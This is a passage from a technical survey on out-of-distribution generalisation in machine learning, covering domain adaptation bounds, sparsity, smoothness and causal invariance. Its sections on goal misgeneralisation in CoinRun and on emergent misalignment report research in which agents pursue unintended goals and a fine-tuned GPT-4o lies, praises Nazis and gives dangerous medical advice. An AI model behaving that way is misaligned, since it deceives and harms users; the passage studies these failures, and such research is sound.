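Singh and colleagues argue that the choice between average and worst case is a value judgement that more data cannot settle. Their example is an engineer who trains a medical model on data from European hospitals, for doctors who may work elsewhere. If nobody makes the choice, one predictor counts as better than another only when its risk is at least as low under every candidate distribution. By that test, neither the shape rule nor the background rule is better than the other. They propose training for a range of criteria between the average and the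 worst case and letting the doctor pick one at deployment. This seems right for hospitals, where the doctor knows the patients and is responsible for them, but someone still has to decide which domains belong in the set.

### What the learner sees, and when

Several related fields also deal with differences between training and deployment. They differ from OOD generalisation in what the learner receives from the new distribution before it has to perform, and in the task it is given.

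| Problem | What the learner has from the new distribution | Task |
|---|---|---|
| OOD generalisation | Nothing | Predict well immediately |
| Domain adaptation | Examples from the target, typically without labels | Predict well on that target |
| Transfer learning | Labelled examples, often few and for a new task | Do the new task after further training |
| Adversarial robustness | At most a limit on how far an attacker can alter an input | Predict well whatever the attacker does within the limit |
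| OOD detection | Nothing until an input arrives | Flag the input if it is unfamiliar |

A developer who uses a thousand unlabelled beach photos to adjust a model before release is doing domain adaptation. So is a clinic that reweights its old records, because it needs information about the new patients to calculate the weights. It is unfair to compare such a system with one built without information about the target unless the difference is stated. Tests of OOD generalisation in this strict sense are zero-shot, meaning that the learner gets no further training in the new situation.

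Adversarial robustness is the worst-case criterion with a particular set of domains. As Arjovsky describes it, an attacker replaces each input *x* with an altered version *T(x)*, subject to a limit such as

$$\lVert T(x)-x\rVert < \varepsilon$$

The set $\mathcal{E}$ then contains every distribution that such alterations can produce. Moving a cow from grass to sand changes the image far more than ε usually allows, so robustness to tiny alterations does not imply robustness to new backgrounds. The converse is also false, because a classifier could work on every background and still be vulnerable to an attack that people cannot see.

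OOD detection and generalisation can require opposite responses to the same input. In the white-pixel example, a detector should flag every photo, while a classifier should give the same labels as before. A system that rejects all beach photos might be an excellent detector, but it has not learned to recognise a cow on a beach.

### A coin in the wrong place

All five criteria assume that every deployment input has a right answer, which the loss function uses. The right answer is obvious for an image of a cow on a beach, but less obvious when several rules fit the training data and the designer never said which one they intended.

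Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe a well-known early case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When they put the coin in random places and tested the agent without further training, it still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

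An agent that pursues the goal "get the coin" earns the same reward on every training level as one that pursues "reach the end". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, and proves that an agent trained under it may remain capable outside the training distribution but pursue the wrong goal. This is goal misgeneralisation, which differs from a capability failure, where the agent would get stuck or die. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one mostly causes accidents.

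Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through a level. Under one, the path comes from an agent that pursues some reward function *R*. Under the other, it comes from a "device" *d*, a policy with no particular goal. Each explanation averages over the possibilities, with prior weights η:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

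The policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and, on average over its paths, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this leaves "low" undefined. The omission matters in practice because a score that seems good may be only slightly above a baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent heading for the end of a level often runs into the coin by accident, and the paper suggests that the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

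Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows more clearly why the criterion has to include the designer's intention. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that choice is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to find lines or yellow things, and the training levels are equally consistent with both. The researchers therefore call it goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is meant to collect lines.

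More varied training can remove the ambiguity. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when training coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent could find coins anywhere in test levels. These changes help because they add levels where the two goals require different behaviour and only pursuing the intended goal earns the reward.

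Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, connect this to the choice between average and worst case. Scale the rewards so that total reward lies between 0 and 1, and suppose that the two goals come apart in a share *p* of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most *p* on average. Training always stops somewhat short of the optimum, say within ε of it, so if *p* ≤ ε it may stop at that policy. The alternative is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the policy's shortfall from the best possible total reward *V* on a level θ:

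$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary searches for the levels where the policy has the most regret. If the policy ignores the coin, these are the levels where the coin has moved. The researchers proved that a policy within ε of the optimum for this criterion is within ε of the best possible reward under any distribution over the same levels. Measuring regret rather than reward also stops impossibly hard levels from dominating the worst case. In their experiments, regret-based training was more robust than ordinary training, though it still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

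The proof assumes that training can reach the levels where the goals differ and that the reward is correct there. The worst-case criterion therefore relies on the designer to specify the intended goal through the reward on unusual levels. If that reward is wrong, training for the worst case will enforce the error. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a more modest problem, predicting from an agent's training history which of two objects it will choose when both appear together.

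### Insecure code and bad advice

Language models can also learn something much broader than their training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In these, an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and gives no warning. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed beforehand.

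When a model is fine-tuned on insecure code, "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "harm the user" both fit the training examples. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a narrow task normally wants only the narrow change. But one could argue that the broader rule is a reasonable inference about what kind of assistant writes such code. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this reading. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, because the context implied a different intention.

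Training loss does not favour the rule that the developer wants. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone if a penalty term is added to the training objective, but the general solution had lower loss and was more robust to perturbations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the broad behaviour to a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) still regard the cause as unresolved because the competing explanations are based on different models, data and training methods.

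Domingues and colleagues also provide the broadest measurements. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, using only prompts from outside the subject of the fine-tuning. If a behaviour occurs at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r′* after it, they score the change as

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

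so 0 means no change and 1 means that the behaviour now occurs every time. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The near-zero result may be a quirk of Qwen's architecture, because the fine-tuning method left much of the network untouched. Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores on tests of capability, so competence mostly carried over. Ministral lost 6.7 points, and part of its high score could therefore be incompetence. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment too, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

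Whether a model counts as generalising also depends on which prompts it is tested with. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When an instruction told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the training examples, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. Like the background rule, these models do well on average if the unusual context is rare, but badly in the worst case.

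## Why generalisation beyond the training data needs assumptions

The levels in CoinRun fit two different goals, and examples of insecure code fit both a narrow rule and a broad one. Philosophers knew about this kind of ambiguity long before neural networks existed. It arises whenever someone predicts new cases from old ones, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

### Green, grue and a red pixel

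In 1946, the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle about induction, which *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) restates with a date in the near future. An object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colours for emeralds in 2031.

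Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the language. "Grue" seems needlessly complicated to us because its definition mentions a date. But if "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green thereafter, people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", and they would think "green" was the complicated one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, learning by induction requires a distinction between predicates that we may project from observed cases to new ones and predicates that we may not. Goodman proposed that "green" is better entrenched, since people have used it in many more past predictions. That describes a human habit, but it doesn't help a newly built neural network, which has no past predictions.

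Aaronson and colleagues give a machine-learning version. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo. Let *x* be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let *y* be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The designer wants the network to output *x*, but it could also learn *x* XOR *y*, which is 1 when exactly one of *x* and *y* is 1. The two rules give the same answer for every photo with a red pixel, but when the pixel is yellow, the XOR rule labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

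The cow and camel example was easier in one respect, because the shape rule and the background rule had different error rates in training. Here both rules have zero training error, however many photos the network is trained on. The classical guarantee holds for both, since it covers only photos with a red pixel. Nobody expects a real network to fail in this way, so the example shows that the classical theory cannot explain even a success that everyone takes for granted. Aaronson and colleagues point out that even when the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the set of available rules are all fixed, the outcome still depends on which rule the learning algorithm selects from those that fit the sample.

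### A world with the labels reversed

No preference among rules works for every possible shift. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, gives a short argument for this. Take any training distribution *P* with two labels, and define a target distribution *Q* that has the same inputs with the labels reversed:

$$Q(x)=P(x), \qquad Q(y\mid x)=1-P(y\mid x)$$

Cho uses a logarithmic loss, but the argument is even shorter with the zero-or-one loss. Every answer that is right under *P* is wrong under *Q*, so for any predictor *f*

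$$R_P(f)+R_Q(f)=1$$

A predictor with 5% error under the training distribution *P* has 95% error under the target distribution *Q*. Any reduction in training risk raises target risk by the same amount. Every predictor therefore has an average error of 50% over the two distributions, the same as random guessing.

No realistic deployment reverses every label, but this is a claim about which shifts occur, and it does not come from the training data. Cho concludes that we have to narrow the range of shifts before we can discuss OOD generalisation. One option is to apply the worst-case criterion only to target distributions within some distance δ of the training distribution. Cho finds this hard to use because training then requires two optimisers with opposing objectives, and nothing in the application indicates which distance measure or value of δ to choose.

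### Similar inputs are not enough

Reversing the labels changes *P(y|x)*, so assuming covariate shift, under which each input keeps its label, rules out such cases. But Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this assumption is too weak to guarantee generalisation. Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the target distribution. A learner with no target data has less information, so the negative results apply to it too.

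A simplified version of their construction uses twelve evenly spaced points on a line, numbered 0 to 11. The training inputs are the odd points, all with label 0, and the target inputs are the even points. Any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of the two sets, and a finer grid makes the shares as close as we like. The covariate shift assumption also holds, but only because no point belongs to both sets.

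Suppose all the even points have label 1 in one world and label 0 in another. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it cannot tell them apart. Any label it gives an even point is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. The theorem extends this to learners that make random choices. For any learner and any amount of data, some labelling gives an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

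In the world where the even points have label 1, no simple cut-off on the line does well on both odd and even points. A natural further assumption is therefore that some rule in the learner's class has low error on both distributions. Ben-David and colleagues proved that this assumption and covariate shift together are not enough if the training and target inputs differ too much. Suppose the learner must choose a cut-off and predict 1 below it and 0 above it. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels are 1 up to 0.7, then 0 up to 0.9, then 1 again. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1.

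ERM puts the cut-off at 0.7, where it misclassifies only the top tenth of the training inputs, and so labels every target input 0. A learner that reweights the training examples to resemble the target uses only the examples above 0.9, moves the cut-off to 1 and labels every target input 1.

| True label of the target inputs | Target error of ERM | Target error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
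| 0 | 0% | 100% |

The learner's data are the same in both rows. The lower row breaks the covariate-shift assumption, but would satisfy it if training and target points alternated between 0.9 and 1, as on the odd-and-even line. Reweighting worked for the clinic that sent some patients to a pharmacist because the clinic's only input was whether a patient had a fever, so both possible inputs occurred many times in the old records. If most inputs occur only once, as photos do, a learner can infer almost nothing about new inputs from the assumption that each input keeps its label.

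These results do not depend on the supports being separate, because the constructions still work for any realistic sample if every point has a tiny probability under both distributions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are often much cheaper to collect.

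### A bound on the target error

Similar inputs and a rule that works on both distributions are sufficient when they occur together, and covariate shift is then unnecessary. The reason is a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of rules that the learner can choose from, and let $D_P(h,h')$ be the probability under *P* that two rules *h* and *h′* give different labels. The bound measures the distance between the two input distributions by how much this probability can change:

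$$d = 2\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|D_{\text{train}}(h,h')-D_{\text{target}}(h,h')\big|$$

Let *h\** be the rule with the lowest sum of training and target risk, and call that sum λ. Then every rule *h* in the class satisfies

$$R_{\text{target}}(h)\;\le\;R_{\text{train}}(h)+\tfrac12 d+\lambda$$

The proof takes three steps. If *h* is wrong about an input, then either *h\** is wrong about it too or the two rules disagree, so

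$$R_{\text{target}}(h)\le R_{\text{target}}(h^*)+D_{\text{target}}(h,h^*)$$

By the definition of *d*, the disagreement under the target distribution exceeds the disagreement in training by at most *d*/2:

$$D_{\text{target}}(h,h^*)\le D_{\text{train}}(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d$$

And if the two rules disagree about a training input, at least one of them is wrong about it:

$$D_{\text{train}}(h,h^*)\le R_{\text{train}}(h)+R_{\text{train}}(h^*)$$

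Adding these up gives the bound, because the two risks of *h\** sum to λ.

If the class has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, unlabelled samples from both distributions are enough to estimate *d*. In practice, researchers approximate such a distance by training a classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs and seeing how well it does. Estimating λ would require target labels, so the user has to assume it is small. The impossibility theorems show that neither *d* nor λ can be left out, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents them as proofs that both have to be small.

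To apply the bound to the cow-and-camel classifier, suppose the classifier can choose only between the shape rule and the background rule, and that the two cues fail independently. The rules disagree on 18.5% of training photos and 78% of deployment photos, so *d*/2 is the difference, 59.5 percentage points. The shape rule has the lower combined risk, 15% in training plus 15% in deployment, so λ is 30%.

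| Rule | Training error | Bound on deployment error | Actual deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 5% | 94.5% | 90% |
| Shape | 15% | 104.5% | 15% |

The bound is nearly exact for the background rule but vacuous for the shape rule, since no error rate can exceed 100%. The distance *d* is the same for every rule in the class, so one rule that fails under the shift is enough to make the bound useless for all the others.

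A single irrelevant pixel has the same effect. If the class contains both "cat" and "cat XOR pixel colour", the two rules always agree while the pixel is red and always disagree once it is yellow. Then *d*/2 is 100 percentage points, and the bound is useless for the cat rule, even though that rule still makes no errors. If only the pixel had changed, the designer could reduce *d* to zero by removing every rule that uses it, but that requires knowing in advance that the pixel is irrelevant. Aaronson and colleagues consider a small *d* far too strong a condition, one that practical cases almost never satisfy.

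### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues look for a guarantee that depends on the rule the learner actually picks. They begin with a measure of how much more common an event can become after a shift, called the weight ratio:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\inf_{E:\;P_{\text{test}}(E)\ge\varepsilon}\;\frac{P_{\text{train}}(E)}{P_{\text{test}}(E)}$$

The infimum is the lowest value that the ratio approaches over all events *E* with a test probability of at least ε. If a rule is wrong about a share ε of test inputs, it is wrong about at least a share $\rho\varepsilon$ of training inputs, so a large enough training set will very probably include an example that the rule gets wrong. The classical guarantee then holds for the test distribution, with $\rho\varepsilon$ in place of ε in the sample size. In the earlier Waterbirds example, where images with mismatched backgrounds become ten times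 as common, the ratio would be 0.1, and the learner would need somewhat more than ten times as many examples.

For the yellow pixel, the ratio is zero, because "the top-left pixel is yellow" has probability 1 in the test and 0 in training. No amount of data is then enough. To get further, Aaronson and colleagues assume that each input consists of *n* separate features and that the true rule is *k*-sparse, which means that it depends on at most *k* of them. The learner also considers only *k*-sparse rules. Write *f* for the true rule, *h* for the learned one, and *A* for the set of features that at least one of them uses. Their theorem concerns training sets of size

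$$m\;\ge\;C\,\frac{v_k+k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

where $v_k$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the rules available for *k* given features, and *C* is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every *k*-sparse rule that fits all the training examples has an error of at most ε under every test distribution in which the features in *A* have the same joint distribution as in training. All the other features can change in any way at all.

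The proof starts from the fact that *f* and *h* depend only on features in *A*, so whether they agree on an input also depends only on those features. The features in *A* have the same distribution in training and in the test, so the probability of disagreement is the same in both, and the classical guarantee already bounds it in training. The term *k* log *n* appears because the learner doesn't know which features matter, and there are at most $n^k$ ways to choose them.

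This takes few examples, as a simple case shows. Suppose there are *n* yes-or-no features and the true rule is a single feature or its opposite, which gives 2*n* candidate rules. A candidate with an error above ε fits *m* random examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, so $\ln(2n/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to eliminate all such candidates with probability 1 − δ. For 1% error and 95% confidence, a thousand features require 1,060 examples and a million require 1,751.

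The features in the *learned* rule have to keep their distribution, as well as those in the *true* rule. Aaronson and colleagues show this with an example. Let the true rule be $x_1$, and let $x_2$ be 0 throughout training. The rule $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ then fits every training example, but if $x_2$ is 1 throughout the test, it is always wrong, even if the distribution of $x_1$ stays the same. A learner that considers only one-feature rules avoids this problem because it cannot choose the XOR rule. Sparsity likewise favours "green" over "grue", because "green" depends only on whether a stone is an emerald, while "grue" also depends on the date.

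If emeralds really were grue, the true rule would depend on the date, which always changes between training and test. This would violate the theorem's condition on the true rule's features, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. The theorem shows that a learner that prefers sparse rules will do well in a world whose rules are sparse, but it gives no reason to think that our world's rules are sparse.

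A further theorem relaxes the requirement that the distributions match exactly. It is enough for the weight ratio, calculated only on the features in *A*, to be at least some *r* > 0, at the cost of roughly 1/*r* times as many examples. There is also a version for noisy labels, where no rule is perfect. If "opt" is the lowest training error in the class and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error, as before, the learned rule satisfies

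$$R_{\text{test}}(h)\le\frac{\text{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\varepsilon$$

Sparsity does not fix the cow-and-camel classifier, because each rule uses a single cue and both are therefore equally sparse. ERM still picks the background rule. The share of photos in which the cues disagree rises from 18.5% to 78%, so *r* is 0.24, and the bound is (5% + 30%)/0.24, well over 100%. In real photos, sparsity might even favour the wrong rule, because a few patches of colour can distinguish sand from grass, while an animal's shape involves many pixels. A preference for simple rules helps against needless additions to a good rule, such as the XOR with a pixel, but not against a spurious feature that is itself simple. This is one reason to compare several training domains and see which relationships stay the same.

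### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the theory with US census data from 2024. They trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on Texans. The data had 711 columns, only 287 of which came from the standard features for this task. The model was a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of less useful columns to zero. They varied the strength of the penalty and repeated each setting with five random splits of the Californian data. The accuracies below weight the groups above and below $50,000 equally.

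| Average number of columns in use | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Increasing the number of columns from 102 to 702 made almost no difference to performance in California but lowered it by 9.5 points in Texas. The denser models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states, which fits the theory.

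The researchers call this an association. They compared the columns one at a time, while the theorem concerns their joint distribution, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the columns it keeps, and these smaller weights might account for some of the benefit. A model with 102 columns is sparse only compared with one that has 702.

### Where the features come from

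The theorem takes the features as given, so Goodman's puzzle arises again in choosing them. Aaronson and colleagues describe each stone by the time *t* and by *e*, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. Suppose someone records *e′* instead of *e*, where *e′* equals *e* until 2030 and 1 − *e* thereafter. The pair (*t*, *e′*) contains the same information as (*t*, *e*). But the grue rule is now just *e′*, while the green rule needs both features, so a learner restricted to one feature will choose grue. The theorem holds under both descriptions, but the true rule is less sparse under the second.

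Aaronson and colleagues accept this dependence and make it one of their premises that experience always arrives through distinguished features, such as sight and hearing. This is reasonable to defend for physical sensors, because a device that measures *e′* needs a clock that a device measuring *e* doesn't, so the two differ in hardware and not just in vocabulary.

The defence is weaker for images. Pixels are distinguished features, but hardly any rule of interest is sparse in them, because a cow can appear anywhere in the frame. A rule for recognising cows could be sparse only in features the network has learned, such as "has horns". Training shapes those features, and if the top-left pixel is always red in the training images, the data do not prevent a learned feature from also depending on that pixel.

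To reduce the dependence on a particular description, Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to rules of the form

$$f(x)=g(Wx)$$

where *W* is a matrix that turns the *n* original numbers into *k* weighted sums, and *g* assigns a label to the result. They call such a rule a subspace junta. If someone replaces two measurements with their sum and their difference, a rule that used one measurement now uses both new numbers, but it still depends on a single weighted sum. The guarantee carries over if the training and test distributions agree once we project the inputs onto the subspace that the weighted sums of the true and learned rules span.

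This generality means the learner needs more data. Even when *g* is a single fixed function, the freedom to choose *W* can make the class flexible enough to fit any labels on arbitrarily many points. Aaronson and colleagues prove this for a *g* that alternates between 0 and 1 in stripes, where the labels can be fitted by choosing a suitable direction for the stripes. They therefore restrict *g* to combinations of a fixed number of polynomial inequalities, which still covers many ordinary neural networks. The sample size needed then grows in proportion to *n*, and they show that this is unavoidable. With sparse rules it grows only with log *n*. The difference, which is very large for an image with a million pixels, is one measure of how much the learner gains from knowing the right features.

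The extension does not solve Goodman's puzzle either, because it allows only for weighted sums of the original features, and *e′* is not a weighted sum of *t* and *e*.

### Smooth functions beyond the training range

A different kind of assumption concerns how quickly the true function can change. In *Into the Danger Zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) study predicting numbers rather than categories. Each input coordinate is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in training, and the test inputs can lie anywhere in a larger box, even entirely outside the training support.

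Earlier guarantees typically take the form "training error plus a distance between the distributions". That distance does not shrink as the learner gets more data, so the guaranteed error never approaches zero. A later paper proves that for a class of very smooth functions, the error goes to zero throughout the larger box containing the test inputs. This result depends only on the size of the box, not on how the test inputs are distributed within it.

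The functions are holomorphic, meaning they extend to complex numbers and have a derivative there. A holomorphic function of one variable equals a power series around each point, so its exact values on one small interval determine it wherever it extends. But a learner has only approximate values, and small errors can grow very quickly outside the training interval. For example, the tenth Chebyshev polynomial stays between −1 and 1 on the training interval but reaches 7,563 at *x* = 1.5. Two smooth functions that differ by 0.001 times this polynomial are therefore within 0.001 of each other throughout the training interval, but more than 7 apart at *x* = 1.5.

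So it matters *how* smooth the function is. Adcock and colleagues describe this with a number $b_i$ for each coordinate, which is larger where the function is less smooth, and an overall allowance κ. If the box extends from −ω to ω in every coordinate, they require the $b_i$ to shrink fast enough along the sequence of coordinates and to satisfy

$$\big(\zeta(\omega)^{2/p-1}-1\big)\sum_i b_i<\kappa, \qquad \zeta(\omega)=\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1}$$

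Here *p* is between 0 and 1 and sets the speed of learning. With *m* noise-free examples, the error falls like $m^{1-1/p}$, apart from logarithmic factors. When *p* = ½, the error falls like 1/*m*, and the $b_i$ must sum to less than κ/2.8 to extend the range by 10%, or less than κ/51 to double it.

The box can be wider in coordinates where the function is smoother, and if the smoothness increases fast enough along the sequence, the width can grow without limit in later coordinates. The theorems cover polynomials and suitably designed neural networks. The researchers also trained networks on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on the equations of fluid flow. In both cases, the error outside the training distribution kept falling with more data, though more slowly than the error inside it.

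Smoothness and sparsity assumptions help with different kinds of change. The smoothness results require every coordinate to vary in training, so they do not apply to a pixel that was always red. Sparsity helps with that pixel if it is irrelevant, but not with a relevant feature that moves outside its training range. Smoothness is also a natural assumption for many physical systems, but it fits labels poorly because a function that jumps from "cat" to "dog" at a boundary is not holomorphic.

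### Exact rules and close approximations

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) make the much stricter claim that a model generalises out of distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. In their view, an approximation fitted to the training data does not meet this condition, however accurate it is on that data.

Their main evidence comes from networks built from ReLU units, a common type whose output is made of straight pieces. They trained such networks, all with 12 hidden units, to compute $x^2$. As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the error inside the training range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends the network used rose only from 10 to 12. More data mostly improved the positions of the bends. Beyond the last bend, the network continues in a straight line, whatever the shape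 of the target. A line that leaves the curve at *x* = 4 with the correct slope gives 64 at *x* = 10, where the right answer is 100. ReLU networks can extrapolate well when the target is itself linear, because the target's structure then matches the network's, and this exception supports their explanation.

"Only" is too strong as a claim about risk. The shape rule for cows and camels is a rough approximation, but its error stays at 15% in deployment. Adcock and colleagues prove that networks that are never exact can have arbitrarily small errors throughout a region outside the training support. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the smoothness results cover a limited box and allow the network to grow with the data, while Rocha and colleagues consider a fixed network at any distance. Rocha and colleagues also say that their criterion is not about accuracy.

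Exactness matters most when small errors accumulate. To add two million-digit numbers, Wei's network has to get every column right. If it had a 99.99% chance of getting each column right, independently of the others, it would get the whole sum right with a probability of about $e^{-100}$.

A learner with an exact class of rules can also tell which questions the training data leave open. Rocha and colleagues tested this on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from a centre. By their analysis, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant test questions, and a model that recovered the exact rule could identify which ones. Groups of neural networks were confidently wrong on those questions, and methods that measure uncertainty by distance from the training data rated them the most uncertain. The result still depends on which rules the class contains. In the red-pixel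 example, a learner that kept both "cat" and "cat XOR pixel colour" as candidates could answer while the pixel was red and decline to answer once it turned yellow. A learner whose class contained only the XOR rule would be certain but wrong after the change.

Rocha and colleagues add that the known remedies for these failures involve a person building the right structure into the network beforehand, such as a symmetry or a conservation law. They see this as a limit on what larger networks and more data can achieve by themselves. Wei's network partly fits that description. Its designer restricted it to small neighbourhoods of digits, and it learned the rule it applied there through training.

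## Invariance and causal structure as grounds for generalising

Sparsity could not separate the shape of a cow from the grass behind it, because each rule used a single cue. But the two cues do differ in how stable they are. The link between grass and cows changes from one place to another, while the link between cow shapes and cows does not. A learner with photos from several places might detect this. The assumption behind invariant prediction is that some function Φ of the input has the same relation to the label in every domain, including domains the learner has not seen:

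$$P_e(y\mid \Phi(x)) = P_{e'}(y\mid \Phi(x)) \quad\text{for all domains } e, e'$$

This rules out Cho's world of reversed labels, unless Φ discards everything useful, and it allows the rest of the input to change freely. We still need a way to find such a Φ and a reason to expect one to exist, for which causal structure is the most developed candidate.

### Causes, effects and interventions

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with three quantities, where the arrow means "nature computes the left side from the right side":

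$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2$$

The *N*s are independent noise terms with mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance σ², and $N_2$ has variance 1. For example, $X_1$ could be exposure to a virus, *Y* how ill the patient becomes, and $X_2$ a thermometer reading. The task is to predict *Y*. σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in another.

| Inputs used | Best weights, σ² = 10 | Best weights, σ² = 20 | Average squared error in the two domains |
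|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (the cause) | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ (the effect) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the weight on the cause, $X_1$, is the same in both domains. The effect, $X_2$, is a far better predictor in training, so ERM on the pooled data puts a weight of 0.94 on $X_2$ and 0.06 on $X_1$. If the thermometer breaks and always shows 1,000, the ERM rule predicts an illness of about 940 for everyone, while the true average is still zero. The rule that uses only $X_1$ is no worse than before.

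The broken thermometer is an intervention. In a structural equation model, each variable comes from an equation $X_i \leftarrow f_i(\text{Pa}(X_i), N_i)$, where the "parents" $\text{Pa}(X_i)$ are its direct causes. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the others unchanged, which produces a new distribution and so a new domain. Arjovsky and colleagues call an intervention valid if it creates no causal loops, keeps the average of *Y* given its direct causes the same, and keeps the noise in *Y* within a finite range. They state that, across all domains that valid interventions can produce, a predictor is invariant exactly when it has the best worst-case risk, and exactly when it predicts *Y* from its direct causes alone. Intuitively, an intervention can make any change to a variable that is not a cause of *Y* without changing the equation for *Y*.

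This result depends on the worst-case criterion and on a very large set of domains. If thermometers never break and σ² stays between 10 and 20, the rule based on the effect is at least ten times as accurate.

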